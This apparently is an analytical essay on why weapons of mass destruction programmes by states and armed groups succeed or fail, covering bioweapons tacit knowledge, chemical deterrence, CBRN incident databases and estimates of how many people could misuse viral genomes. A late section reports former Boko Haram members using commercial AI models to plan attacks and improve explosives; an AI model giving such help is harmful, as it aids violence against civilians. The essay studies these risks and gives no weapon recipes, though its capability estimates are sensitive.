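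In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how long Soviet and American scientists took to learn bioweapons work. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new institute, Vector, with accomplished virologists who had never worked on weapons. They needed about five years to acquire the extra skills, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. The Americans had no such teachers, and former staff told her that about two decades passed before they felt they knew enough about their agents to use them as weapons.

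The American biological programme recruited from leading universities but lacked unified leadership. About a dozen agencies had a say in its decisions, and officials reorganised it repeatedly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley develops this point in an exchange with reviewers of her book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). The programme had no equivalent of General Leslie Groves, who kept politicians informed about the wartime atomic project and defended its budget, so its projects stopped and started as support came and went.

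The Soviet programme had plenty of money and political support but suffered from secrecy and fear. Nolan (2015), in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, reviews the evidence from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews. Managers kept researchers from talking to colleagues, sometimes even in their own laboratory, and KGB officers reported on them. Some scientists falsified results to protect themselves, and others carried out orders they knew would fail. When the government occasionally relaxed the rules to push a project forward, results improved. This is some of the best evidence for Ouagrham-Gormley's thesis, because the organisation changed while the country and the technology stayed the same. The early American programme, also highly secretive, had similar problems.

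Both superpowers also lost tacit knowledge when they moved work to new sites. The new teams had the documents but still faced long delays and repeated failures. Such knowledge can be lost even when a technology is mature. In the early 2000s the United States struggled to reproduce a material for its Trident missile warheads because many of the specialists who knew how to make it had retired.

Smaller programmes did worse. Iraq started with a reasonable scientific base but replaced many of its professionals with members of the ruling party. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, its bombs would have destroyed most of their own contents. South Africa spent more than $30 million over twelve years and produced only poisons for assassination. Its scientists were free from political interference, but the director, Wouter Basson, used that freedom to enrich himself.

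### Objections to the tacit-knowledge thesis

In the roundtable, Hymans objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never clearly defines success. South Africa's programme, for instance, did what the government asked of it, since death squads used its poisons extensively. It failed only if success means mass killing, which may never have been its aim.

She replies that success means a working weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that definition, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, although their armed forces were dissatisfied with the results. Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed.

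A more serious objection concerns a 1979 accident in which anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet Union was still years from finishing its anthrax weapon, but Hymans says the leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. He infers that mass death may be easier to cause than the controlled effects that armies want. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that the leaked product was unfinished, and that an agent is not a weapon until it has gone through production and testing. This is a fair point about definitions, but it doesn't fully answer Hymans, because a programme's failure to meet military requirements is a poor measure of its potential for catastrophic harm.

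The political scientist Alexander Montgomery asks how such a dysfunctional Soviet programme managed to produce anything. The historical sociologist Lynn Eden, who introduces the roundtable, says the programme produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits the country's earlier research and a few directors who found ways around the system. She adds that by the 1960s the Soviet Union had achieved about as much as the United States, despite a twenty-year head start. The programme concentrated on genetically engineered agents in its last two decades, but she found that this work never got beyond exploration. Other accounts describe agents with enhanced virulence, which is compatible with her finding if those agents stayed in the laboratory.

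Montgomery also rightly points out that a programme with so many problems is a poor test of genetic engineering, because a better organisation might have succeeded with the same science. Her cases show that expertise and management were serious obstacles up to the early 1990s, but not how large those obstacles are with today's tools. She does not treat the barriers as fixed. When Montgomery suggested letting hostile states waste money on weapons they couldn't make, she objected that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another."

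### Why the United States stopped and the Soviet Union expanded

If the two superpowers had similar biological weapons capabilities by the 1960s, feasibility cannot explain why they then made opposite choices. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme and ordered its stocks destroyed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its work in secret.

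The United States had little to lose by ending its biological weapons programme. Biological weapons act slowly and unpredictably, which makes them awkward in battle, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that it was not in the country's interest to develop a cheap means of mass killing that poorer countries might copy. The public was also turning against military research, partly because of the Vietnam War and partly because thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah in 1968 after a trial of nerve gas, a chemical weapon.

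Technical disappointment played some part in the decision to stop, since the programme had never produced a weapon that suited American military plans. But large trials in the 1960s had persuaded some officials that biological weapons could work over wide areas, so the United States was not giving up weapons it had found impossible. In Meselson's argument, evidence that the weapons worked was a further reason to stop, because working weapons would be more dangerous if they spread.

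Soviet motives are harder to establish, because many archives remain closed and much of the evidence comes from defectors and former staff. Soviet officials seem to have suspected that the American renunciation was a trick. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, told the leadership that molecular biology could produce new kinds of weapons. Military money would also help rebuild a field that Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favoured, had wrecked with his campaign against genetics. The treaty provided for no inspections, so cheating carried little risk.

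Even without inspections, the treaty made the work harder. A government that has to hide a programme splits it into small parts and chooses staff for loyalty, and tacit knowledge spreads worst under those conditions. The treaty was designed to change incentives, but it also reduced organisational capacity.

Neither superpower used its biological weapons in war. Japan had attacked Chinese towns with disease in the Second World War, but Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* finds no major use by a state since, and no equivalent of the Cold War's nuclear near-misses. Its first explanation is difficulty, but that accounts for Iraq and South Africa better than for the superpowers, whose weapons worked.

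### Radiological weapons: tested and then dropped

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In May 1941, *Astounding Science Fiction* published a Robert Heinlein story about radioactive dust, and an American government committee listed the same idea among the military uses of atomic fission, alongside submarine engines and bombs.

Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter reconstructed the American and Soviet radiological weapons programmes in a 2020 article, which they discuss in Kaplan's interview *Death Dust*. Both countries tested the weapons, but neither adopted them. In The International Security Podcast's *The Little-Known History of Radiological Weapons* (2021), Bidgood says the American programme ended in about 1954 and the Soviet one in about 1958.

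Radiological weapons turned out to be harder to make and maintain than they looked. In the United States, they also needed scarce production capacity, which the government prioritised for making plutonium for nuclear bombs. Once both countries had large nuclear arsenals, radiological weapons offered little that nuclear or chemical weapons did not.

Support from senior individuals also mattered. The Soviet programme had such supporters, and it faded when they died or retired. The American programme never had backing at that level. Its advocates also could not cite a rival programme to justify it, because American intelligence knew nothing of the Soviet work. Soviet intelligence knew a good deal about the American programme and probably overestimated it. The Soviet programme ended a few years after the American one, which suggests that fear of the American programme had helped to keep it going.

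Potter, Bidgood and colleagues later extended the research to Britain, Egypt and Iraq. Their *Death Dust* found no evidence that any of the five countries ever deployed the weapons. Britain lost interest after testing a nuclear bomb in 1952. Iraq built and tested prototypes in the 1980s but gave them up without ever having a nuclear weapon, so the arrival of a better weapon can't explain every case. The evidence for an Egyptian programme is circumstantial. *Death Dust* compared explanations based on outside threats, bureaucratic politics, scientific enthusiasm, resources and prestige, and concluded that no single theory fits all five countries.

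This history fits poorly with the technological imperative. At least three governments had the means, paid for tests and then lost interest. No treaty forced them to stop, and a later American and Soviet attempt to negotiate a ban failed. The weapons were feasible but not useful enough to justify the effort. That judgement could change, and Bidgood points to Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that many analysts think could carry a warhead designed to increase radioactive fallout.

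### Chemical weapons: unused in one war and used in others

Chemical weapons were the most accessible of the four. By 1939 any major power with a chemical industry could make them in bulk, and its army had seen them used in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but not their possession, and many of the states that joined reserved the right to retaliate with them. All the main powers in Europe held stocks during the Second World War, but none used them on a significant scale on European battlefields.

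Deterrence is the usual explanation for why Germany and the Western Allies did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Churchill and Roosevelt both publicly threatened retaliation, and the Allies moved chemical weapons close to the front to be able to carry it out. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari, and the gas killed dozens of people. Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than any Allied gas, but its advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. By the time Germany was desperate enough to consider using them, Allied bombers could reach all its cities.

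Gas was also of limited use to armies that wanted to move quickly. Its effect depended on the weather, it contaminated ground the attacker hoped to cross, and it did much less harm to troops with masks. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that military culture reinforced these doubts. Officers who disliked gas had neglected to train for it, so their forces were poorly prepared when political leaders became interested.

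A taboo is a shared belief that a weapon is illegitimate however useful it might be. It cannot explain every case of restraint. The German government murdered millions of people, many of them with poison gas, so it was not holding back out of moral revulsion. The taboo probably had more influence in Britain and the United States. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it, mainly for practical reasons, including the risk of German retaliation against British civilians. He gave way, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors" at once.

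The best evidence for deterrence is that the same governments behaved differently towards different enemies. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 but not against Britain or the United States a few years later. Japan used chemical weapons repeatedly in China but largely avoided using them against American forces, who, unlike the Chinese, could retaliate in kind. Both governments had the means in each case, and their moral views had presumably not changed, but the likely retaliation differed.

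Iraq followed the same pattern. From the early 1980s it attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons, which worked well against massed infantry with poor protection. Iran had little ability to retaliate, and other governments did little to punish Iraq. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people. But in 1991 Iraq did not use its remaining stocks against the American-led coalition, which had warned of severe retaliation. The coalition's soldiers were also better protected than Iran's had been, so deterrence may not have been the only reason Iraq held back.

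Syria had built its chemical arsenal largely to deter Israel, but used it on its own people during the civil war. An attack with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus in August 2013 killed hundreds of people, or well over a thousand according to the American government. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stocks. It then carried out further attacks, many of them with chlorine, a common industrial chemical. By one count, there were 161 chemical attacks in the war. Repeated use without serious punishment may have weakened the taboo against chemical weapons, though Syria's constant denials suggest that the government still expected to be punished if it admitted using them.

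Nuclear weapons offer stronger evidence for a taboo. According to Brill's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the US nuclear arsenal peaked in 1967 at 31,255 weapons, and the country also had more than 40,000 tons of chemical weapons. It was then fighting in Vietnam against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons, and it didn't use its own. Fear of Soviet or Chinese involvement and a shortage of suitable targets were also reasons not to use them, so the taboo is only part of the explanation. But fear of retaliation by the enemy explains much less here than in wartime Europe.

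### Whether difficulty or incentive explains more

Difficulty, including poor organisation, mostly explains why weapons programmes fail to produce a working weapon. It is why Iraq and Libya had no nuclear bomb after years of trying, and why Soviet engineered agents stayed in the laboratory. Incentives explain more of what happens once a weapon works, including the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons, the end of the radiological programmes and the very uneven use of chemical weapons.

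Iraq is the clearest case of technical difficulty affecting which weapons a state obtains, because Saddam Hussein's government pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at once, with heavy spending and similar management. It succeeded with chemical weapons, which are the easiest to make, but its biological weapons were poor and it never built a nuclear one. The programmes differed much less in motive and organisation than in technical demands, so feasibility predicted the order of success fairly well.

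Difficulty and incentive are also hard to separate, because some of what looks like technical difficulty was the result of weak demand. The American biological programme was disorganised partly because political leaders gave it low priority. With wartime urgency and a manager like Groves, the same scientists might have achieved much more.

All these comparisons rest on a small number of programmes, and secrecy affects which ones historians know about. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological programme only after scientists defected around 1990. South Africa announced its nuclear weapons only after dismantling them. Studying only known programmes may therefore make weapons look harder to build than they are. Intelligence agencies have also overestimated weapons programmes, most famously Iraq's in 2003.

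Interviews have weaknesses too, because experts' answers can depend heavily on how a question is put. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He first said it would be easy, but after she asked him to go through the stages, he decided it was not so simple. American veterans reacted the same way. The exercise shows how readily experts overlook skills they take for granted.

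Montgomery wanted her to put her cases in a table so that readers could see which conditions went with success. She replied that the conditions affect one another too much for a table to represent them well. The ratings of organisation and incentive below are rough judgements, made with knowledge of how each programme ended.

| Programme | Feasibility for that state | Cost | Organisation | Incentive | Outcome |
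|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear, 1940s | Possible with an enormous effort | Over $1 billion for one bomb's uranium | Strong after a slow start | Very strong: fear of a German bomb | Working bombs, used in 1945 |
| Chinese nuclear | Possible, with a weak industrial base | Heavy for a poor country | Strong under Nie | Strong | Bomb in nine years, never used in war |
| Iraqi nuclear | Doubtful | About $1 billion | Poor | Strong at first | No bomb |
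| American biological | Shown in trials | About $700 million | Divided and unstable | Weak | Small arsenal, given up in 1969 |
| Soviet biological | Shown for natural agents but not engineered ones | About $35 billion | Rigid and secretive | Strong | Large stocks, never used in war |
| South African biological | Not shown for mass killing | Over $30 million | Corrupt | Assassination | Poisons only |
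| American and Soviet radiological | Shown in tests | In America, competed with plutonium production | Short of lasting support | Weak once nuclear arsenals grew | No deployment |
| Chemical, Europe, 1939–45 | Easy for major powers | Affordable | Good for production, patchy for use | Weak: fear of retaliation | Large stocks, almost no battlefield use |
| Iraqi chemical, 1980s | Within reach | Affordable | Adequate | Strong: little risk of retaliation | Repeated use |

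## Armed groups and lone attackers: attempts, failures and their use of AI

Armed groups rarely have the budgets and laboratories that Iraq had when it failed to build a nuclear bomb, but some have fewer reasons to hold back. A government that uses a catastrophic weapon risks retaliation against its cities, while a group that has no territory, or whose leader expects the world to end, has much less to lose. If catastrophes were rare mainly because few people want them, the most fanatical groups should have come close to causing one.

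### The most serious attempts

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected an apocalyptic war, had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars in donations and trained scientists. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) describes its leader, Shoko Asahara, as having an almost fetishistic affinity for weapons of mass destruction. Few groups have combined money, education and willingness to this degree.

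Its biological programme failed anyway. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult experimented with anthrax, botulinum toxin, cholera, Q fever and Ebola. Ackerman and Jacome blame the failure on harmless strains and crude delivery. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, researchers have paid much less attention to this failure than to the cult's chemical attacks. Much of the evidence comes from former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, whose team interviewed senior members of the cult, some of them on death row.

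Danzig thought chemical weapons were more accessible to Aum than biological ones because they demanded less practical skill. He said a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Iraq also did much better with chemical weapons than with biological ones, so technical difficulty seems to affect groups and states similarly.

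Even the chemical programme fell far short of its aims. Aum had the will and the money to build a plant to make the nerve agent sarin by the ton, but never got it working properly. In January 1995 a newspaper reported chemical traces near the cult's buildings, and Aum, fearing discovery, hurriedly destroyed most of its stock. That March it attacked the Tokyo underground with a fresh batch made in haste, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

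Al-Qaeda had less scientific talent and started later. In a 1999 memo that a journalist found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later became its leader, wrote that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make, so talk about feasibility had helped to create the motive. The group invested heavily in chemical and biological research and may have developed some workable chemical devices, but it never showed that it could use them in a serious attack. Osama bin Laden also told a Pakistani nuclear scientist that al-Qaeda had material for a bomb, but what it had bought was probably radioactive waste.

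In the autumn of 2001, anthrax letters posted to American journalists and politicians killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. If the FBI was right, one man made a much better biological agent than Aum did with all its money. He didn't need an organisation, because his employer had already given him the training, the equipment and a legitimate reason to handle anthrax. The sender also chose a means of delivery that could not kill many people, and mass killing may not have been the aim.

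The Islamic State had resources closer to a government's. At its height it had some 30,000 fighters and ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City. Its forerunner, al-Qaeda in Iraq, set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The CIA officer who led the operation against the bombers said that the blasts, rather than the chlorine, caused all the deaths. The Islamic State used chlorine dozens of times and then, between 2015 and 2017, made mustard gas that was much less concentrated than what armies used in the First World War. It used these weapons mainly in battle, where they killed few people compared with its guns and explosives.

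| Actor | Resources | Apparent aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–95 | Hundreds of millions of dollars, trained scientists | Mass killing | No successful biological attack; 13 dead in the Tokyo sarin attack |
| Al-Qaeda, 1990s–2001 | Money and a safe haven, few specialists | Mass killing, or a deterrent | No serious operational capability |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | One expert with a state laboratory, by the FBI's account | Disputed | 5 dead |
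| Islamic State, 2014–17 | Territory, taxes, some 30,000 fighters | Battlefield advantage and terror | Repeated use, low lethality |

Ackerman and Jacome attribute part of this record to the difference between an agent and a weapon, which also needs a way to deliver the agent to many people. States usually develop the agent and the delivery method together. For a group, delivery is often as large an obstacle as making the agent, so knowing that a group has a dangerous substance is little help in estimating how many people it could kill.

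### What the incident databases count

For years, analysts argued mostly from prominent cases like these. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced a database that would allow statistical work, the *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compiles the database, which covers 517 events from 1990 to 2016 in which non-state actors sought or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

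Events in POICN include attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots", provided that the act was deliberate, involved or threatened violence, and was not under a state's direct control. The compilers use only public sources. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) explains that they leave out incidents without an ideological motive, such as a poisoning for money.

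Of the 517 events, 400 involved chemical agents, 107 biological, 55 radiological and 18 nuclear, with some events counted more than once. Attackers have therefore shown the most interest in the materials that are easiest to get. Ackerman and Jacome define a weapon of mass destruction by its catastrophic effects, and they found no case that was unequivocally an attack with one. The nearest candidates are doubtful, such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed several thousand people. It counts only if the cause was sabotage, which the company that ran the plant claimed and many others deny.

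Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes an updated version with 593 events up to 2024. Its figures give rough values for the later terms in the expected-harm formula. Of the 593 events, 284 (48 per cent) were attacks or attempted attacks. At least 65 of these (about 23 per cent) killed somebody with the agent itself. The known death toll over 35 years is 546, or about two per attack or attempt. By comparison, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 by hijacking airliners.

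Only 28 of the 284 attacks used a biological agent, and since 2011 all the biological attacks have used toxins, which are poisons made by living things and cannot spread from person to person. The last radiological attack or attempt was in 2009. Attacks of all kinds cluster around a few groups, with peaks in the early 1990s from Aum, in 2007 from al-Qaeda in Iraq and between 2014 and 2017 from the Islamic State. At least 43 per cent of the attacks happened in or around an active insurgency. Motivated groups with a secure base account for many of the attacks, and the number of attacks falls when these groups lose their base or their members.

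The coding rules leave out some of the deadliest individuals. In a separate database of people rather than events, Binder found twelve lone attackers who had each killed at least five people with these materials, and 203 between them. All twelve had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. They used ordinary poisons and killed more people than the Tokyo and anthrax attacks combined, which suggests that scientific skill is a poor predictor of deaths at this scale. This is weaker evidence about catastrophic attacks, which would need far more skill.

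Reliance on public sources also skews the numbers. The United States accounts for 21 per cent of the events, and Binder suspects that American attackers are over-represented in his data on individuals mainly because American courts publish more. The data also leave out plots that intelligence services stopped quietly and those that groups considered briefly and dropped, so the true share of intentions that led to an attack is probably lower than 48 per cent.

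### Why attackers choose guns, bombs and vehicles

The abandoned plots contain some of the best evidence on motive. Binder found 32 plots that the attackers chose to give up, and at least 12 of them led to a conventional plot. A couple living in Britain first planned to use the toxin ricin and then turned to a bomb. An Islamic State cell in Sydney in 2017 dropped a chemical plan, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and went back to a chemical plan when that failed. These people wanted to kill, but most had no strong attachment to a particular weapon, so when one method proved difficult they switched to another.

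The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed in 2007 that terrorists prefer weapons that are multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe (MURDEROUS). In *Power to the People* (2020), Audrey Kurth Cronin similarly expects violent groups to adopt technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple, transportable, concealable, effective, multi-use, mature, commercially available and customisable.

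Destructiveness is one of nine items on the first list, and effectiveness is one of ten on the second. Most of the other items concern how easily and dependably an ordinary person can use the weapon. A pathogen might be the most destructive weapon but less reliable, harder to use and more dangerous to its user than a rifle. The lists are plausible, but nobody has validated them against a full record of attackers' choices, and neither list weights its items. An attacker who cared only about the number of deaths would rank weapons differently.

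The attacks fit the lists well. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. In 2016 a gunman with no scientific training killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. On New Year's Day 2025 a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14, one more than Aum killed on the Tokyo underground.

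CSIS attributes terrorist groups' preference for proven technology to the penalties for failure. If a new type of bomb doesn't explode, the group wastes scarce materials and is embarrassed. Testing the bomb gives the police more chances to notice. Terrorist groups therefore tend to adopt technologies that others have already made cheap and reliable, and to combine them in new ways. The attacks of September 2001 combined two familiar methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

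Lack of education is a weaker explanation. In *Engineers of Jihad*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found that engineering was by far the most common subject among militants who had attended university. Many groups could therefore find people able to learn technical work. But a group usually benefits more from having these recruits make conventional bombs, which bring results within weeks.

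### Why biological attacks are rarer still

For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera asked biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience why biological attacks are so uncommon. They said that biological weapons are hard to make, which most writers on the subject accept, and that they are also bad weapons. An attacker cannot control when a virus takes effect or whom it infects, and vaccinating one's own side in advance would be hard to hide. For almost any practical goal, a gun, a bomb, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and easier to control.

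This argument is strongest for attackers with political goals and supporters to protect. CSIS makes a similar point about the Islamic State, which would not want to infect large numbers of its own sympathisers. The argument is weaker for agents such as anthrax that do not spread between people, since an attacker can choose victims more precisely. It hardly applies to someone who wants to kill indiscriminately. For this reason, CSIS considers cults and "nihilistic" individuals, who hate society as a whole, the greater danger. Such people are few, and most are not good at running long projects with others.

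Olvera also reports two attempts to estimate how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Both start with a large population and remove the people who lack something necessary. In the first, Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 academic biologists (40,000 faculty and 60,000 doctoral students). He assumed that about three-quarters had the basic laboratory skill and that only 20 to 30 per cent had access to the right equipment, which left 20,000 to 30,000. He assumed about a third of those could work out the method for themselves, which left 6,000 to 10,000. Including biologists in industry might multiply that by 1.5 to 3.

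Sharkey's middle figure is 20 to 30 per cent of the whole 100,000. Taking that percentage of only the 75,000 skilled people would have given 15,000 to 22,500, and a final answer of 5,000 to 7,500. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the assumptions.

Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, began with a wider population of 400,000 to 700,000 that included technicians and people in industry. He then made three cuts:

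| Requirement | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting population | | 400,000–700,000 |
| Rare know-how for the hardest step | 1 in 10 | 40,000–70,000 |
| A laboratory with the right equipment | 1 in 10 | 4,000–7,000 |
| Unsupervised access for hundreds of days without discovery | 1 in 100 | 40–70 |

Before the cut for secrecy, Montague's estimate was 4,000 to 7,000 people, close to Sharkey's 6,000 to 10,000. Most of the gap between their final estimates therefore comes from secrecy, which Sharkey did not count separately. Olvera says the two experts disagreed about how hard the most difficult step is and about whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. On the second question, investigators later established that Ivins had spent unusually long hours alone in his laboratory at night in the weeks before the letters, and nobody had stopped him. But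 he already had the material, and he needed weeks rather than hundreds of days.

Multiplying the shares assumes that the requirements are independent, which is unlikely because people with the rare know-how probably acquired it in a well-equipped laboratory. If everyone with the know-how also had the equipment, Montague's estimate would be 400 to 700. Both estimates also include everyone who could do the work, whether or not they want to. If one capable person in 10,000 had the motive, Sharkey's upper figure would imply one dangerous person in the country, and Montague's original estimate would imply less than a one per cent chance that there was one.

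### How much comfort the quiet years give

Nobody has yet killed on a catastrophic scale with a biological weapon outside a state programme, and the years without such an attack put a limit on how likely it can be. Suppose the chance of an attack is the same every year, p, and that one year does not affect the next. The chance of no attack in n years is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that we can't reject at the usual 95 per cent level is the one that would produce such a quiet run only 5 per cent of the time:

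(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Thirty years without an attack are therefore still consistent with an annual chance of nearly 10 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in the next decade would be about 65 per cent. Eighty years without an attack would lower the limit to about 4 per cent a year. These are upper limits, not best guesses. Laplace's rule, a common way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives an annual chance of 1/(n + 2) after n years without an attack, or about 3 per cent after thirty years. Both the thirty-year upper limit and Laplace's estimate are far too high for a government to ignore, and the record alone can't lower them much.

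Counting attempts instead of years gives a tighter limit, but one that is weak evidence about capable groups. If none of the 284 attacks in Binder's data was catastrophic, the same formula implies that the chance that an attempt will be catastrophic is at most about 1 per cent. But most of those attackers used crude poisons and had no prospect of killing thousands. Only Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State put large resources into the effort. All three failed, which gives an exact upper limit of 63 per cent on the chance of success. There are good explanations of why they failed, but three cases are too few to show that a fourth such group would probably fail.

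The calculation also assumes a constant rate. If the means become easier to get, the quiet years before the change are weak evidence about the years after it. A quiet decade is mainly useful for contradicting predictions that an attack is nearly certain within a few years.

### What armed groups do with AI

AI is the latest technology that might change the rate. Until the summer of 2026, most published evidence suggested that armed groups had been slow to adopt it. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, called their use "largely ad hoc and experimental". He reviewed three cases in which an attacker had used AI in preparing offline violence: an explosion in Las Vegas, a school stabbing in Finland and a device thrown onto subway tracks in New York. AI did not appear to provide anything in these cases that would have been hard to get another way, and at least two of the three may not have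 been terrorism.

Wells also noted that organised criminals had taken up AI much faster than terrorist groups, especially for fraud. Both had access to the same free or cheap tools, so feasibility can't explain the difference. Criminals could make money with AI immediately, while most terrorist groups were already getting what they wanted from existing methods.

CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent but not to produce many highly sophisticated attacks. A chatbot can organise information that is mostly online already, translate it and answer follow-up questions. It cannot provide nerve, trusted accomplices or experience under pressure, and untrained attackers often fail because they lack these. CSIS approvingly quotes the complaint that many claims about terrorists' use of AI rest on imagined worst cases rather than on what groups have done with it. Broekaert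 and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, trace such claims to a technological determinism in terrorism studies, which portrays extremists of every kind as quick and skilled adopters. This view resembles the technological imperative, but it concerns groups instead of states.

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a field study of the Nigerian insurgents known as Boko Haram. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members. ADF Magazine reports that they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members described both main factions using commercial AI models to plan operations, identify captured equipment, deal with faulty weapons, improve explosives and review attacks afterwards.

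Each faction had specialist AI units of between five and twenty people, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions up to a commander or the unit, which consulted an AI model and sent advice back down. Foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State supplied laptops and subscriptions and ran training courses, one of them for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. A small unit with a connection could serve a whole faction even where internet access is poor, as in neighbouring Chad, where only 13 per cent of people were online in 2025.

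Former members believed that the advice had helped them. One told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with the help of AI that 20 were sometimes enough. But according to HSToday, her study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS quotes a stronger passage, which says that several improvements together enabled complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks, that no single improvement would have allowed. But that passage doesn't compare a group that has AI with a similar group that lacks it.

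Such a comparison would be hard to make from interviews. The foreign trainers brought military experience and contacts as well as AI, and a group that has lost 60 men may decide to send fewer next time without AI advice. Former members may also exaggerate, or misremember where an idea came from. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, whereas Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. According to ASIS, the AI use itself was mostly in 2024, so it involved models much weaker than today's. AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then.

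Despite these weaknesses, Juelich's study gives reason to treat the earlier lack of public evidence as only weak evidence that groups were not using AI. Earlier researchers relied mainly on propaganda, court cases and other public traces, and an insurgent unit that keeps its AI use secret leaves few of those. Her findings are still compatible with the sceptics' view that AI does not provide new kinds of capability, since the group used it to do better at what it already did.

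Some of the former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, according to HSToday, but their factions' use of AI stayed conventional. This fits the lists of attractive weapons, given that the group was fighting a war over territory. The effect may still have been large. ASIS puts the death toll of the Boko Haram conflict at about 43,000, nearly eighty times the known toll from all the chemical, biological and radiological attacks in Binder's data. A slight improvement in conventional warfare could therefore kill more people than a large improvement in such weapons that nobody manages to use. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that public discussion of chemical and biological scenarios overlooks how extremist groups are actually adopting AI.

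People acting alone may benefit differently, because they have no organisation to begin with. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, told DW that chatbots had taken on new roles in such attacks. Small Wars Journal reports that the number of documented plots involving AI rose significantly in 2025. Some increase was inevitable as chatbots replaced search engines for hundreds of millions of people, so the rise does not by itself show that AI made any of the plots more dangerous.

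Someone can accept the whole history of failure and still be worried if they think that Aum and its successors failed because the barriers were high, and that AI and synthetic biology are now lowering them. The American government's fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction after 2001 was badly exaggerated and helped bring about the invasion of Iraq, but that does not show that the present warnings are wrong. The new warnings come from the heads of AI companies and not from politicians, which makes them more credible to some people. These executives know what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of how armed groups choose weapons.

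Montague's figures allow a rough estimate of how much such help could matter. If AI gave everyone in his starting population the rare know-how, the number of Americans able to do the work in secret would rise tenfold, from 40–70 to 400–700. On Sharkey's figures, the same change would only triple the number, to 20,000–30,000. Trials with novices can test how much of that know-how AI supplies. Advice alone would do little to provide equipment or reduce the risk that a colleague notices, although automated laboratories that carry out work to order might weaken both barriers.

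## Technologies held back: case collections on restraint

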